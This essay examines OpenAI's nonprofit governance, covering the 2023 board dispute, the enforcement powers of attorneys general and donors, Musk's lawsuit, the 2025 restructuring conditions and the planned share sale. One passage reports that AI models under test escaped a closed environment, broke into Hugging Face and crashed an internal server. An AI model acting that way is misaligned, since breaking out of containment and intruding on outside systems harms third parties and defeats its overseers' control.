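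### A dispute about candour

The directors said they could not trust Altman, a reason the board of any company might give for firing its chief executive. No known evidence shows them ordering OpenAI that week to give up a profitable product for humanity's sake, which would have set the mission clearly against the investors' interests. Personal relations also complicated the dispute. Toner had co-written a paper in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. At one point he had supported removing her from the board, but a few weeks after the paper appeared he voted with her to remove Altman.

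The firing is therefore weak evidence that the board was willing to put the mission before money. The reaction to it is stronger evidence about who held power, because most of the staff and investors did not know what Altman had allegedly been dishonest about. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports Nadella's testimony that even he "never got clarity" on that. If the directors had named a specific danger to the public, some of the staff might have backed them. But the shares would still have been at risk, and Microsoft would have had the same reasons to offer everyone a job.

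## Who can make a nonprofit board put its mission before investors?

OpenAI's directors chose to fire Sam Altman in 2023. If they had kept him, hardly anyone outside the board could have made them put the mission first. American law gives that power to the directors themselves, state attorneys general, the IRS and, in limited cases, donors.

### The people who can enforce a charity's purpose

Directors have the most influence from day to day. They can refuse a deal, replace the chief executive or outvote a colleague who neglects the mission. But OpenAI's directors elected one another, so if the whole board neglected the mission, no shareholders or outside members could vote it out.

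A state's attorney general is its chief legal officer and supervises charities on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have authority over OpenAI. In Delaware, where OpenAI's founders registered it, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the attorney general has the main responsibility for protecting charitable assets, even when the charity comes from another state. Both officials can demand information and take a charity's directors to court.

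The IRS can withdraw a charity's tax exemption or tax insiders who take more from it than they should. These penalties work best against private enrichment. The IRS cannot order a board to delay a risky product, and withdrawing the exemption would mostly hurt the charity.

Members of the public usually cannot sue because they lack standing, a personal legal stake in the dispute. A shareholder who sues a company has money at risk, but OpenAI's purpose is to benefit everyone, so no ordinary citizen has a stronger claim than any other. The courts therefore leave the matter to the attorney general. This protects charities from lawsuits by anyone who dislikes their decisions, but a charity may neglect its purpose unchallenged if the attorney general is busy or uninterested.

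Donors are usually in much the same position once they have given the money. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit business. The main exception is a charitable trust, which can arise when a donor gives money for a specific purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms.

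### Musk's lawsuit

Musk relied on this exception when he sued in 2024. He had given OpenAI $38 million in seed money on the condition, he said, that it share its technology openly and remain a nonprofit.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered Musk's request to stop OpenAI from removing its business from the nonprofit's control. She found his standing too uncertain, but Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, thinks her ruling suggests that the core claim could succeed if someone with clear standing brought it. Fortune reported that another of Musk's complaints failed because neither he nor Zilis, the former OpenAI director, was still involved with the organisation.

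OpenAI (2025) then asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. The judge refused in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she called the evidence unclear but ruled that Musk could sue even though he had donated through an intermediary.

The outcome depended on whether Musk had sued within the three-year limit. OpenAI said the time had run out because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and it set up the for-profit business in 2019. According to the Daily Journal, Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said had removed the profit caps. The 2023 terms still capped returns, but the caps rose over time. Michigan Public (2026) reported that on 18 May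 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed.

The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose (Fortune, 2026), and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. But the trial, which few donors could have paid for, did put directors and executives under oath, and much of what the public knows about OpenAI's board comes from their testimony.

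### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general did not have this problem with standing. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, the new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

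According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), this would have left the nonprofit with only a minority shareholder's powers and the attorneys general with almost no oversight of the business. If the company then grossly neglected its public benefit, only its shareholders, the people most likely to profit from that neglect, could have gone to court.

OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice says Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, prompted the change. Public campaigns and Musk's pending lawsuit probably helped. OpenAI (2025) admitted no fault and told Bonta in a letter that month that it was meeting its legal obligations and would continue to.

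In late October both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring, subject to conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists California's conditions, and Delaware's are nearly the same. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When those directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it.

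Besides its 26% stake in the company, the Foundation received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed when caution would serve the public better. The table draws on the group's comparison of the three arrangements.

| | Before October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
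|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's role in the business | Manages it | Minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19%, by press reports | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Attorneys general oversee | The nonprofit's management of the business | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |

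The attorneys general can also enforce the agreements. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or a sale of control. Bonta cannot veto such a step under the agreement, but he would have time to ask a court to stop it.

### Control without most of the shares

The Foundation kept control of the board in 2025 through a separate class of stock, Class N, which gives it the right to appoint directors. It holds this stock in addition to its 26% stake in ordinary shares, which would normally carry about a quarter of the votes. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell that entire stake and still control the board. As long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, the company also needs its written approval to change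 the mission or sell major assets.

The Foundation has still lost some control. Only it can appoint directors, but it shares the power to remove them with shareholders, who can do so by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, which is three people on a board of nine. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. If the Foundation had sold its stake, two thirds of all the shares would be enough, so its ordinary shares give its control some protection. In either case, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

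A bigger loss is that the nonprofit no longer manages the business. It chooses the directors who do, and on matters other than safety and security they may balance the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision where the two could conflict and the mission might not take priority. The nonprofit has also lost its reserved right to govern AGI, so it must rely on its safety powers and its choice of directors. OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a safety and security decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had any say over the company's contract with the Pentagon, for instance.

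### Nonprofit control in practice

By September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. When the Foundation reviews the company's directors, most of its board members are therefore reviewing themselves. The agreements require annual training on the two sets of duties, which may help a conscientious director recognise a conflict but does not remove it. Six of the ten also had business ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

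On 9 September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI had until late October to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano would satisfy Delaware's version of this condition if he stayed off the company's board. He may not satisfy California's version, which calls for a "current" director, because that could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Bonta is unlikely to object to an extra independent director on those grounds.

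The best evidence that the safety committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's case. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that it had met no resistance. He was describing his own committee, but under oath. It would help to know how long the delays lasted and what they cost. It is also unclear whether they came after the 2025 agreements, since the committee's authority dates from September 2024.

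A harder test came last July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. After the AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

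It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee before the attack. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. The committee has authority over how OpenAI develops and releases models, but a veto over releases does little to stop a model from doing harm during testing. Catching such problems takes people who follow the work closely, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

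The group checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. It rated five as met and three as potentially broken, including the rule that safety decisions consider only the mission. For eight others, it could only presume that OpenAI was complying. The campaigners had opposed the restructuring, but they found no clear breach. Their stronger complaint is that much of the arrangement cannot be checked.

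OpenAI has publicly defended itself by pointing to the Foundation's wealth. After the January 2026 ruling, it told Bloomberg Government that the Foundation was already among the best resourced nonprofits ever. OpenAI did not answer when CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole role. The description is still strange, because a committee of the nonprofit can halt the company's releases.

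Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic and concludes that all three, despite their different structures, resolve any tension "in favor of financial interest". The word "any" is too strong if Kolter's account is right. OpenAI also paused some training and testing of its Astra models in August because of their hacking abilities, although it is unclear whether the nonprofit was involved. But delays and pauses cost the company fairly little, so they are weak tests of whether the board puts the mission before investors. The Foundation is not known to have made the company give up a large and lasting source of profit since the restructuring.

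### The investors' side and the planned share sale

The opposite worry is that directors who serve a mission are not accountable to investors. The terms give some grounds for this, since OpenAI's investors cannot appoint a director and would struggle to remove one, and the board must ignore their financial interests when it decides safety questions. A supporter of the mission would say the arrangement is meant to work this way, and investors who know the terms can choose not to invest.

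Both worries can be right. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal to the company first, their powers would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk. The directors would then be safe from investors without doing much for humanity, and the attorneys general would be the main check on them. Bracy says Bonta's office confirmed, in reply to a public records request, that it is investigating OpenAI.

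OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes Altman calling this an "ill-advised moment to go public". On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the sale had been delayed to the first half of that year. In the meantime, OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It lowered both targets because investors showed less interest than it expected.

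A public sale need not affect the Class N shares, since California's agreement preserves the Foundation's powers for as long as it holds those shares. The Foundation's board could give them up, however, and Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that these powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the sale. Issuing new shares would also shrink the Foundation's ordinary stake, which may already have fallen to about 22% after a funding round in March 2026.

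The stock sale could make the arrangement easier to examine, because a company going public must tell investors about serious risks, and a charity's power to halt its products is plainly one. Bracy and Aguilar have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to delay the sale or attach conditions until OpenAI fully explains those risks. The commission, however, has proposed requiring less disclosure from the most highly valued newly public companies.
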